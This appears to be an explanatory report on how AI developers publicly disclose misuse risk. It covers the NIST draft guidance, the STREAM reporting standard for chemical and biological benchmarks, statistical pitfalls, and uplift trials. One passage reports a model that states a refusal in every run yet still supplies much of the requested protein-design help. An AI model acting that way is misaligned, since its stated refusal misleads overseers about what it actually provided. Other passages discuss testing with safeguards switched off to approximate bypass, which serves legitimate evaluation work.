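# Public Transparency Reports on AI Misuse Risk

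## What a misuse-risk report is and who reads it

A transparency report on AI misuse is a public document in which an AI developer explains how people could deliberately use its model to cause harm, how the developer assessed that risk, and what it does to reduce it. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish these reports, usually alongside a new model and often under the name "model card" or "system card". The harms range from fake sexual images of real people to cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons. Accidents and models that act against their operators' wishes are separate subjects, though the same document often also covers them.

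Much of the vocabulary here comes from a US government draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote it. The draft covers "dual-use foundation models", which are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called weights) that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. It doesn't cover smaller, specialised models, although the institute acknowledges that people can misuse many of those too.

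### Misuse risk, marginal risk and threat profiles

Misuse risk is the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm. It depends on how likely the harm is and how large it would be. A dangerous capability alone therefore doesn't determine the size of the risk. The institute also considers the motives, resources and number of people who might misuse the model, and the defences that society already has.

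Suppose a criminal gang wants to lock up a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. The gang has to trick an employee into giving up a password, move from that employee's account to the important machines, run software that encrypts the files, and collect the money without being traced. A current model can write the e-mail to the employee and do much of the technical work. It helps much less with turning the ransom into money the gang can safely spend. The institute describes harms to public safety in general as chains of tasks, only some of which get easier with a model. The other tasks often involve physical infrastructure, distribution or complicated dealings with the physical world.

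Suppose the e-mail works three times in ten without a model and six times in ten with one, and everything after the e-mail succeeds one time in ten either way. The model then doubles the gang's chance of success at any one hospital from 3% to 6%, so most attacks still fail. But if the model also makes attempts so cheap that the gang tries fifty hospitals instead of five, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.15 to 3, a twentyfold increase. Most of that increase comes from the number of attempts, which a test of how well the model writes e-mails would not measure. The institute wants developers to consider, among other things, whether a model lets people do harm more often, more cheaply or on a larger scale.

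Marginal risk is the difference between the outcome with the model and the outcome if people had only existing tools. The institute's whole draft uses risk in this sense and counts other AI models as existing tools. The size of the marginal risk depends heavily on which tools are in the comparison. The model in the example doubles the odds for a gang that would otherwise have no AI, but it might add almost nothing for a gang that already uses last year's model. A developer could therefore truthfully report almost no marginal risk for every release in a long series while the total risk climbed. A reader who sees a claim of low marginal risk should first check which tools the model was compared with.

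A threat profile describes the particular danger that such an assessment addresses. In the draft, it has four parts: the malicious task, the people who might attempt it, how they would use the model, and how harm would result. One capability can belong in several profiles. The institute's example is the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, which a criminal organisation and a nation state would use differently. Without threat profiles, readers can't tell from a heading like "cyber risk" whether the developer had teenagers or intelligence services in mind, and a test result that is reassuring about one group could be worthless for judging the other.

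### The recommendations of Practice 7.1

The draft has seven objectives, which run from identifying misuse risks before training to monitoring a model after release. The last objective is disclosure, and Practice 7.1 under it deals with transparency reports. The institute wants developers to publish them regularly and to include their plans for improving safety and security. It makes seven recommendations:

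1. Share the methods and results of evaluations, from before and after release, of the model's capabilities, its risks and the measures against them, with as much detail as the developer can give without endangering public safety.
2. Describe the safeguards, including how they differ between distribution channels (the routes by which people get the model, such as an app, a cloud provider or downloadable weights), with as much detail as leaves the safeguards still effective.
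3. Share information about the training data that bears on misuse, such as its sources and the criteria for selecting and filtering it, "when possible".
4. Set out the steps that companies building on the model should take to manage misuse risk.
5. Share relevant details of the internal processes behind risk assessments and behind decisions to develop and deploy.
6. Make the reports public and update them on a regular basis, for example with each new major version of the model.
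7. Consider aligning the reports with existing public commitments: those that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 summit in Seoul.

Each of the first three recommendations has a qualifier, and the developer decides how broadly that qualifier applies. The draft has no procedure for outsiders to contest that decision.

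The list is also less detailed than the rest of the document. Under every practice, the institute gives examples of records that could show whether a developer had followed it. For capability tests, these include a description of the method detailed enough to reproduce it. For an exercise with a red team (people whose job is to make the model or its safeguards fail), they include the team's expertise, level of access and time. For a release decision, they include the grounds for judging that the developer had managed the risk adequately. Under Practice 7.1, the only example is "A public transparency report." The detailed records appear again under Practice 7.2, which covers sharing with other developers, deployers and companies in the supply chain "as appropriate". A developer could therefore follow the draft by publishing a fairly general report and sharing the detail needed to reproduce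 its tests only with other firms. Later reporting standards, such as STREAM for tests of dangerous capabilities, are meant to put more of that detail in the public report.

### An unfinished and voluntary draft

The institute calls the guidelines voluntary, presents the practices as examples, and accepts alternatives that achieve the same objective. Legal duties to publish come from other sources, notably California's SB 53.

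NIST does not appear to have finished the guidelines either. It issued a first draft in July 2024, received comments from more than 70 experts, and released a second draft on 15 January 2025 with comments open until 15 March, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The second draft put more weight on marginal risk and added long appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cyberattacks. Five days after its release, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had given the draft its definition of a dual-use foundation model and part of its mandate. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned NIST's AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

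NIST's second draft is probably dormant. The last event in the timeline kept by a policy tracker, Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, is the close of comments in March 2025. A year later the second draft was still on NIST's list of current drafts, but so was the first draft, which it had superseded, so the listing is little evidence that the second draft was still active. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a final version, a replacement or a formal withdrawal.

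NIST has moved on to narrower guidance about how to test models. Its draft AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark tests. In November 2026 the agency opened comments, until 22 February, on a draft about measuring uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they already had. The title of the announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), uses "SI" rather than "AI" because the president ordered federal agencies that September to write "superintelligence" instead. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes how unevenly agencies have adopted the change. The 2025 draft is still the source for NIST's view of what a developer should publish after testing.

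### From model cards to several kinds of document

Model reports predate the worry about misuse. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as one- to two-page documents to accompany trained models. Each card would list the model's intended and out-of-scope uses, describe the data, and break down performance by group, such as age or skin type, because a good average can hide a high error rate for some people. The two sample cards covered a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that scores comments for toxicity. Mitchell and colleagues wrote mainly for people who would use such a model in good faith and needed to know where it would fail.

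General-purpose language models changed what developers had to describe. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 was about 60 pages long and drew on the work of more than 50 outside experts, who had tested, among other things, whether the model would help with weapons and cyberattacks. The word "system" reflected a scope wider than the model itself, since the filters and usage rules around a model also affect what people can do with it. Such documents still include the tables of scores and statements of intended use found in the 2019 format. But misuse risk depends on the best result a determined person could get out of the model, and average scores are a poor guide to that.

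Model reports are now one of several kinds of document that readers easily confuse, because one company may publish four of them that all cite one another.

| Document | Subject | When it appears | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model report (model card, system card) | One model or a small family: tests, risks, safeguards | With the model's release | Anyone |
| Safety framework | The developer's standing rules on which capabilities call for which safeguards | Once, with later revisions | Anyone |
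| Periodic risk report | The risk from the developer's models at a given date, sometimes including unreleased ones | At intervals | Anyone, often with redactions |
| Threat intelligence report | Real misuse that the developer found and disrupted | At intervals | Anyone |
| Confidential incident report | One serious event | Soon after the event | A government agency, sometimes affected companies |

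A safety framework states what a developer intends to do, and a reader needs the model report to see whether the developer did it. Threat intelligence reports cover what users did. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) reports that Anthropic's September 2026 edition included a domestic surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali, work on electronic warfare software in China, and guidance software for weapons in Yemen. It says these reports are meant to help governments, security teams and rival developers spot similar threats, and to ground policy in real cases. They are also useful to anyone who reads model reports closely, because a developer's threat profiles are forecasts and cases of actual misuse are the nearest thing to a check on them. The institute wanted developers themselves to compare past risk assessments with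 what similar models had turned out to do. A published case can show that a developer overlooked a threat, but a lack of cases may just mean that nobody detected any.

Incident reports are confidential because an early account may expose a victim or a weakness that has not been fixed. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) treats notifying the government and informing the public as separate steps. That guidance covers AI agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take, so it applies to misuse only by analogy. For misuse itself, the 2025 draft makes a looser recommendation that developers define which events they will report, put verified reports into a standard format, and share them with incident databases and other developers.

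### The readers and their decisions

Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that a company should begin by identifying who will read a report and what those readers have to decide. Both spent decades working on corporate sustainability reporting. They also have a stake in how companies report, because Wallace works at Partnership on AI, which has published its own disclosure recommendations and is one of Allison-Hope's clients. Their starting point is still sound, because the readers of a misuse report want quite different things from it.

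To decide whether to believe a result and what to study next, researchers need to know the tasks, the prompts, how much effort went into getting the model's best performance, and the comparison group. The outside evaluators who the institute hopes will become a profession of auditors need more of the same information.

Deployers, the organisations that offer a model or a product built on it, decide whether to use the model and what protections to add. Their products may inherit the model's misuse risks, and the institute treats the developer's information as the starting point for deployers' own precautions. A firm that uses the model through a programming interface needs to know which of the developer's filters still apply. A firm that downloads the weights should probably assume that few of them do, unless the report is explicit that they do.

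Governments decide whether to legislate, when to enforce, and whether to warn a health ministry or power grid operators. They depend on the reports less than other readers do, because they hold classified knowledge about weapons and attackers that no developer has, and they can run their own tests, as NIST's centre did with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. But they cannot easily see a model before its release, or a company's reasons for releasing it, unless the company cooperates or they have the legal power to compel it to.

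The public is the hardest audience to write for. Individuals decide whether to use a product and whether to report something they have seen to the police or the developer. Campaigning groups and journalists decide what to press companies and legislators about. Few of them will read a hundred pages of test results, so they need a plain statement of the main dangers, how sure the developer is, and who in the company decided to release the product.

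Allison-Hope and Wallace doubt that one document can satisfy everybody. To decide what each document should include, they borrow a test from financial reporting, under which information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the main readers' decisions. They think benchmark scores matter to researchers and customers by this test but are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers. For misuse this seems only half right, because a virology test score becomes useful to a minister, but only once the developer explains which step of which threat profile it bears on and what score would have stopped the release. The 2025 draft lists this kind of analysis among the records developers should keep for their capability tests, but not among the things they should publish.

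The two authors also want reports that readers can compare across companies and from year to year. A voluntary guideline that lets each developer choose its own practices does little to achieve this. Developers don't write these reports for people who want to misuse a model, but such people can also read them to learn which requests the filters catch and which model did best at the task they have in mind. The institute included its qualifiers about public safety and working safeguards for this reason, though they also mean that reports leave out some detail other readers could use.

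## Reporting benchmark tests of dangerous capabilities

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model can do or help with something that could cause serious harm. Developers often use benchmarks for these evaluations because they can put the same questions to every new model. Suppose a model report's only information about biological weapons is that the model scored 62% on a 200-question test of laboratory troubleshooting. Despite the precise number, the reader doesn't know how hard the questions were, whether the model's safety filters were on, what a virologist would have scored, or what score would have worried the company.

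STREAM ("A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports"), from August 2025, lists the details that would make such a number useful as evidence. It covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. Its drafters consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, and a report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum or a whole point for meeting the fuller version. The details must appear in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for expert scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. The points are for reporting only, so a developer could run a poor test and still get top marks by describing it fully, because readers would then be able to see that the test was poor.

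### What the test has to do with the threat

Under STREAM, a developer first names the capability that each test measures and the threat profile it is relevant to. The developer also explains why the test is a suitable measure of that capability and how it differs from the real task. Without this information, a reader who sees the 62% may mistake laboratory troubleshooting for the whole of "biological risk", although an attacker would also have to obtain a pathogen, produce enough of it and spread it.

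A joint heading such as "chemical and biological" can even lead readers to assume that both risks were tested when only one was. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists biological tests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 but no chemical tests, internal or external.

STREAM also requires a sample question and answer, with dangerous parts blacked out if necessary, and a note on whether the sample is typical. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) shows why, using the example of a private set of 33 questions in Anthropic's report on Claude 4. Anthropic described the set as a test of knowledge about biological weapons and particular steps towards making them. Readers can't tell whether the questions required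 recalling facts or planning, or whether a general summary would have earned full marks, so they could draw opposite conclusions from the same score.

Finally, the developer must state how much the test could prove. A low score on an easy test can be strong evidence that a model lacks a capability, which evaluators call "ruling out" the capability. But a high score on the same test may show very little, because real laboratory work is harder than answering questions about it. Without this statement, readers tend to give every test in the report equal weight.

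### How the questions were written and marked

The largest group of criteria, nine of the 28, covers how evaluators built and scored the test. Under these criteria, the developer reports how many questions the test has and, if evaluators gave the model only some of them, how they chose which ones. The developer also describes the answer format and the scoring rule, and says who wrote the answer key and who checked it.

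The format alone can change what a score means. If each question has five options and one right answer, random guessing scores about 20%. If the model must select every correct option and no others, guessing scores about 3%, so a score of 62% is much more impressive.

OpenAI's April 2025 report on its o3 model gave results from a single-answer version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later ran the two models on a harder version that required them to find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader who saw only the first pair of scores would have seen no improvement in virology. Reed and colleagues think the easier format may have reached its ceiling. SecureBio published its recommendation of the harder format only after the o3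 report came out, so OpenAI could hardly have flagged the difference at the time.

When people grade written answers, STREAM covers the graders' number, qualifications and recruitment, whether they knew which answers came from a model, how often they disagreed and how they settled disagreements. For automated grading, the developer names the grading model, describes its instructions and states whether anyone compared its marks with those of human experts. Without this information, readers will probably treat a score of 62% as a simple count of right answers, although it also depends on how the answers were graded. An answer key that rejects a correct quantity because it is in the wrong unit makes a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. A lenient key has the opposite effect, and a grading model may favour answers from models in its own family.

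### How hard the testers tried

Elicitation means everything testers do to draw out a model's best performance. Under STREAM's three criteria for reporting it, the developer identifies the version of the model tested and how it differed from the released one, lists the safeguards that were active and any attempts to get round them, and describes the prompts, tools, extra training, computing limits and number of attempts. The score is a lower bound on what the model can do, as OpenAI wrote in its o3 report, but readers are likely to take it for the maximum when these details are missing.

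The number of attempts shows how far above that bound a determined user might get. If a model solves a certain problem three times in ten, its expected score on one attempt is 30%. A user who tries five times and can recognise a correct answer has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, chance of getting one, if the attempts are independent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that testers may also give a model less computing power and fewer tools than people will have once it is in use. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), most evaluations of AI risk tend to underestimate the worst case, and established methods can't support high-confidence assurances about it.

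Refusals also distort scores. In April 2026, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological content filter switched off. On a test about laboratory work with especially dangerous human pathogens, the later version refused 0.1% of the questions and scored 64.7%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. If refusals count as wrong answers, Opus 4 scored below 10%, and a reader who saw only that score would think the model knew almost nothing about pathogens. Leaving refusals out creates a different problem, because each model is then scored on a different set of questions.

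A model that refuses a task may still help with it. On one of SecureBio's protein design tasks, GPT-5.5 included a refusal statement in every run but still earned points, because the "alternative" it then offered often met many of the criteria for the original task. So the developer should state how many questions the model refused and how the graders treated what came after the refusal.

STREAM recommends that developers ideally test a model both with and without its safeguards. Testing without them approximates what a user could get from the model after bypassing them. SecureBio tested only one version when it measured how often GPT-5.5 refused harmful requests. GPT-5.5 refused less often than GPT-5.4, but the GPT-5.4 figure included the effect of content filters and the GPT-5.5 figure did not. SecureBio therefore drew no conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse such requests after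 release.

### A score of 62% against experts' 60%

STREAM requires developers to report suitable summary figures for model performance, usually the average and best scores, with a margin of error and the number of runs. Developers also report results under other test conditions, such as with extra tools, or state that they tested no others. The criteria for the human baseline, which readers compare with the model's score, cover the number of participants, their qualifications, recruitment and scores, and the time, resources and incentives they had. A developer without a human baseline must explain why and offer another point of comparison.

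To see what these figures do, return to the invented test. The model answered 124 of 200 questions correctly, which is 62%. The standard error, a measure of how much such a score varies by chance, is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200) ≈ 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points.

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 55% to 69%. It estimates how the model would score on a large pool of similar questions, assuming the 200 questions are a random sample from that pool. Suppose experts averaged 60% on the same test, and the company hoped to show that its model was below expert level.

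The model scored two points higher than the experts. If its true rate were exactly 60%, it would still get 124 or more questions right about three times in ten, so the result doesn't establish that the model is better than the experts. A company could truthfully report "no statistically significant difference from experts", and a hurried reader might find that reassuring. But ruling out the capability would require evidence that the model is worse than the experts, and the interval runs from five points below their score to nine points above it. The model would have had to get 106 questions or fewer right for the whole interval to fall below 60%.

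The experts' average is also uncertain. If it came from 15 people whose individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, its interval would run from about 52% to 68%, and the gap between the model and the experts could plausibly be anywhere from 8 points in the experts' favour to 12 points in the model's. Readers can't see most of this uncertainty if a report gives "62% versus 60%" without the number of experts.

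Test conditions can raise or lower the expert baseline. Experts who are rushed or have little reason to try score low, making the model look more dangerous than it is. The model looks safer when experts answer only questions in their own specialism, because they score higher. SecureBio notes that its experts often answered only some of the questions. On its hardest biology test, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert but one, who had answered just two questions.

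Without a human baseline, readers usually compare a model with earlier ones. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro made this comparison and showed moderate gains over earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google's chart, Gemini came out ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favors Gemini, because the experts had taken the harder version of that test. As with marginal risk, comparing Gemini only with earlier models would have hidden how well it did against experts.

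Readers also need to know which kind of error a margin covers. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score on the 322-question virology test as 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3 points, from at least ten runs. By the formula above, the choice of questions alone could add about five points of uncertainty either way, so the 0.3 can only describe variation between runs on the same questions. Reporting that variation is legitimate, but a reader who takes it as the margin on the model's general virology skill will be far too confident. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, separates accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on similar questions. It uses a statistical model that also estimates how difficult each question is. On results from 22 language models and three common benchmarks, this approach often estimated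 the uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

Such a margin does not account for weak elicitation, a faulty answer key or a test that has little to do with the threat. In the invented example, the model's true ability on the task could be well above 69% if the testers gave it poor tools.

### Why the rule-out condition comes first

The final group of criteria covers how the developer interprets the results. The developer states its conclusion about the model's capability and risk, explains which results led to it, and describes what results would have led to a different one. For full credit, the developer also states whether it had recorded that description beforehand, in public or with a credible outside party.

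The timing matters because a company that sees the invented score of 62% before it has set a condition has several respectable-sounding ways to discount it. It could decide that only a score clearly above the experts' would be a concern, that the right threshold was 70% all along because the questions are easier than real laboratory work, or that this test was never central to the assessment. Each of these positions might be reasonable if taken in advance. But they don't tell a reader much when people who want to release the product adopt them after seeing the score, because those people could have found some argument of this kind for almost any score.

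Suppose instead that the company had written before the test, "We will treat expert-level troubleshooting as ruled out only if the upper end of the 95% interval is below the expert average of 60%." With 124 correct answers, the upper end is 69%, so the condition is not met and the company must look for other evidence or apply the safeguards it had planned for a capable model. STREAM still allows the company to change its mind if it learns something new about the test, as long as it acknowledges the change.

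Developers can fairly object to rigid rules because they weigh many pieces of evidence together and can't foresee every combination. Reed and colleagues accept this and suggest publishing an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk than expected, which seems a reasonable compromise. For example, a developer could commit to treating the risk as higher if the model beat the expert average on two out of three named tests, and could then explain any departure from that.

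The other criteria in this group cover things readers tend to make assumptions about when a report leaves them out. One is a forecast of how much better the model might do within three to six months as people find better ways to use it, or within 12 to 24 months if anyone can download the weights. Without it, readers may treat a score from the week of release as permanent. Another is how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, since readers will otherwise assume the team deliberated carefully, when it may have had only two days. The developer must also describe any notable disagreement or uncertainty about what the results meant, or state that there was none.

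### Understanding a result, rerunning a test and getting the same answer

Understanding a test result, rerunning the test and getting the same result require different information, but people often call a test "reproducible" without saying which they mean. To understand the 62%, a reader needs the threat profile, the question format, a sample question and the baseline. To rerun the test, a researcher needs all the questions, the same version of the model, the settings and the grading method. To judge whether the results match, the researcher needs all of that and some idea of how much scores normally vary, because a second run that produced 60% would not contradict the first.

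If a developer publishes every setting used in a benchmark test but no baseline, researchers can repeat the test but can't interpret the result. If it explains the test well but keeps the questions private, readers can understand the result but have to trust the developer that it is correct.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured how often enough information is public to rerun a benchmark test. They collected 101,955 published results for 5,816 models and checked whether a few basic settings were reported for each combination of model, benchmark and scoring metric. These settings included the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations. For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had published results. In these cases,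 outsiders reported an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and developers reported 0.0%.

These figures cover AI benchmarks in general, so they are only indirect evidence about tests for weapons capabilities, and the settings they track are a small part of what STREAM covers. Still, they suggest that few published tests could be rerun from the details reported. Independent checks are also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because the threshold does not account for random variation.

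Tests of dangerous capabilities face two further obstacles that better record-keeping can't remove. The first is that the tested versions are private. SecureBio had access to its two versions of GPT-5.5 for one week, with the biological filter off. A researcher who pays for the released model gets a version that may differ, with the filter on. If that version scored far below 64.7% on the pathogen test, nobody could tell whether SecureBio had made a mistake, the model had changed or the filter had blocked the answers.

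The second obstacle is that the questions are private, often for good reason. Questions about making weapons may themselves be hazardous. Once a benchmark is on the internet, its questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which may memorize the answers. Publishing one sample question is much less risky than publishing the whole set. It helps readers understand the result, though it doesn't let them rerun the test.

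An independent tester can avoid part of the problem by asking many companies' models the same questions, as SecureBio does with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. NIST has begun a similar programme using questions that the models can't have seen in advance. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme starts with models that handle images as well as text, so it doesn't yet help test for biological weapons capabilities. STREAM also lets a developer withhold sensitive details without losing points if an independent party has seen them and publicly attests to what it found.

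Even a complete description of a test may be of little practical use to outsiders. The Norwegian research institute Simula reviewed Anthropic's report on two 2026 models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, large computing budgets or configurations that customers can't get. When the review appeared, outsiders couldn't have rerun any of the tests, because a US export control directive had led Anthropic to shut both models down for every user.

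*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper, describes a wider pattern in which claims become harder to reproduce as more depends on them. Outsiders can often check a model's score on a public benchmark, but they can rarely check the claim that it is safe enough to release, which rests on private versions, private questions and the company's own judgement.

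### How three reports from 2025 compared

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three model reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 (specifically Opus 4) and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed of their time, so the results probably overstate the quality of the industry's reporting. Some other companies had published no report for their main model, or too little for a comparison. All three reports came out before STREAM existed, so the companies could not have written them with its criteria in mind.

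For most tests, two analysts independently graded each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and sent their judgements to the companies for comment. At first only one analyst graded the Gemini report, for lack of time. All three had helped to write STREAM, so they knew what each criterion was for but were also unlikely to question whether it mattered.

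They scored each benchmark separately, so one report can have several scores.

| Report | Released | Criteria met at least partly | Useful detail | Missing detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 of 20 on one laboratory protocol test; 8 of 22 on long-form biological risk questions | Clear account of how OpenAI had changed the protocol test from multiple choice to written answers | Confidence intervals for the virology test |
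| Anthropic Claude 4 | 22 May 2025 | At most 11 of 23 on any test | Thresholds for individual tests | A sample from the private bioweapons questions |
| Google DeepMind Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 June 2025 | At most 5 of 19 on any test | Labelled confidence intervals for the virology test | Expert scores |

The denominators differ because some criteria apply only to certain tests. A multiple-choice test has no graders to describe, for instance.

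Reed and colleagues took the best example of each criterion from the three reports and found that 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly satisfied, eight of them fully. (The total is 23 rather than 28 presumably because some criteria are alternatives.) No single test came close to that combined score, so each company was leaving out details that a competitor had already published without obvious harm. Only OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores for the virology test, and only Google gave confidence intervals. Some of these gaps would take a few minutes to fill, since the number of questions and the expert scores are often in the benchmark's original paper.

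None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria, even partly. Three of these matter most for the invented 62%: sample questions, a full account of elicitation, and a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusions. Anthropic came nearest on the last with its thresholds for individual tests, but it didn't explain how results on several tests would combine into a higher risk level. OpenAI had such indicative thresholds internally. Reed and colleagues suspect that companies left out some elicitation details because of security worries or commercial value, and suggest that they show these details to an independent party instead.

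The comparison can't show which model was the most dangerous or which company tested best. Google might have run excellent tests and written little about them. It also covers only three reports from a single season, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

### Guidance and gradings since then

As of early December 2026, STREAM appeared to have no second version and no edition for cyberattacks or other kinds of misuse. Nobody seems to have published an assessment of 2026 model reports against its criteria, so it is hard to tell whether the gaps from 2025 have closed.

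Simula's reviewers compared Anthropic's 2026 report with four of its earlier ones and with reports from OpenAI and Google. They found the same limits on outside checking at all three companies, though Anthropic gave more information than the others about competing models and about test questions that had leaked into training data. They also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about that leakage. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that safety frameworks had become fuller but sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds. Without a threshold, a developer has nothing definite to compare a benchmark score with, even if it reports the score well.

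Government guidance has focused on running tests and analysing the results. NIST's draft AI 800-2, released in January 2026, is for technical staff at any organisation that evaluates language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST does not seem to have published a final version. In August it issued another draft, AI 200-2, on building custom evaluations.

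In July the international network of government AI institutes (NAAIMES, 2026) published a best-practice document for automated evaluations. The document includes advice on elicitation experiments but leaves the interpretation of results out of scope, so a developer could follow it closely and still publish a score of 62% without explaining what the score implies. STREAM's last group of criteria is meant to address this, but STREAM is voluntary and covers only chemical and biological tests.

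Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that average accuracy isn't enough without a measure of reliability. The comment is about AI agents in general, but the point also applies to misuse. A beginner who can't tell a good protocol from a bad one needs a model that is right nearly every time. An expert can discard nine bad answers and use the tenth, so a model's best score may matter more than its average when assessing the risk from experts.

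Even a well-reported benchmark is useful only while models can still fail it. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 beat the human experts on all four of its question-and-answer tests, except for one expert who had answered two questions. A developer can no longer use such a test to rule out expert-level knowledge, whatever condition it sets in advance. Tests of hacking skill are also becoming too easy. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a warning from Stanford's AI Index that models are mastering within months tests meant to challenge them for years. Testing firms have responded with harder tasks, such as breaking into a restricted network. For biology, developers increasingly need trials with human participants to show what people can do with a model's help.

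## Reporting human trials and red-team exercises

A benchmark tests a model on its own, but most misuse also requires a person to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and do any physical work. Uplift trials therefore test people and models together. Researchers give all participants the same task and randomly assign them to work with or without the model. Both groups usually have ordinary internet access, since an attacker would have it too. Graders mark the results, ideally without knowing which group each one came from. The estimated uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates.

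Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may also be more motivated or better with computers, and researchers could mistake the effect of those advantages for uplift. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance and in their access to the model, and researchers can estimate how much of the result chance might explain. According to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, when a task doesn't divide neatly between a person and a model, testing the two together is the only way to get a directly meaningful result.

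### What readers need to know about a trial

STREAM's scored criteria cover only benchmarks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the paper that introduced the standard, add preliminary guidance on uplift trials, based on interviews with people who had run them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) goes further, with 33 guidelines that draw on medicine, psychology and other fields, though nobody has yet tested whether following them improves a study. Between them, they suggest that a report should state at least:

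- how many people took part, how the researchers recruited them, and what experience they had of the subject and of AI, since "novice" could mean a philosophy graduate or a biology student who has never tried this procedure;
- which tools each group could use, and how the researchers kept AI away from the control group now that search engines display AI answers;
- how long participants had, because someone may learn in two months what they couldn't in two days;
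- what the task was, why the researchers chose it, and how it differs from the dangerous activity it stands in for;
- how graders defined success, and whether they knew which group each result came from;
- how many people in each group dropped out or broke the rules, and how the analysis treated them;
- which versions of the model participants used, whether these changed during the trial, and what training participants had in using them;
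- which safeguards were active.

The report should also state how participants were paid, because real attackers may be highly motivated, while participants on a flat hourly wage have little reason to persist with a frustrating task.

Dropouts can hide uplift or create a false appearance of it. Suppose the weakest participants without the model give up, while equally weak participants with the model stay and fail. If the researchers count only those who finished, they include these weak participants only in the model's group, and the model looks less useful than it was. The usual remedy is to count all participants in their randomly assigned groups and treat dropouts as failures.

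### Eight successes against five

Suppose 40 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task, half of them with a model. Eight of the 20 with the model succeed, and five of the 20 without it. The success rates are 40% and 25%, so the estimated uplift is 15 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 20 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 20) ≈ 0.146, or 14.6 points.

The 95% interval therefore runs from about minus 14 points to plus 44.

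The company could truthfully report "no statistically significant uplift" because the interval includes zero. But the interval also includes an uplift of 40 points, which would raise the success rate from 25% to 65%. The estimate of 15 points is halfway between 0 and 30, so the result is about as consistent with an uplift of 30 points as with no uplift.

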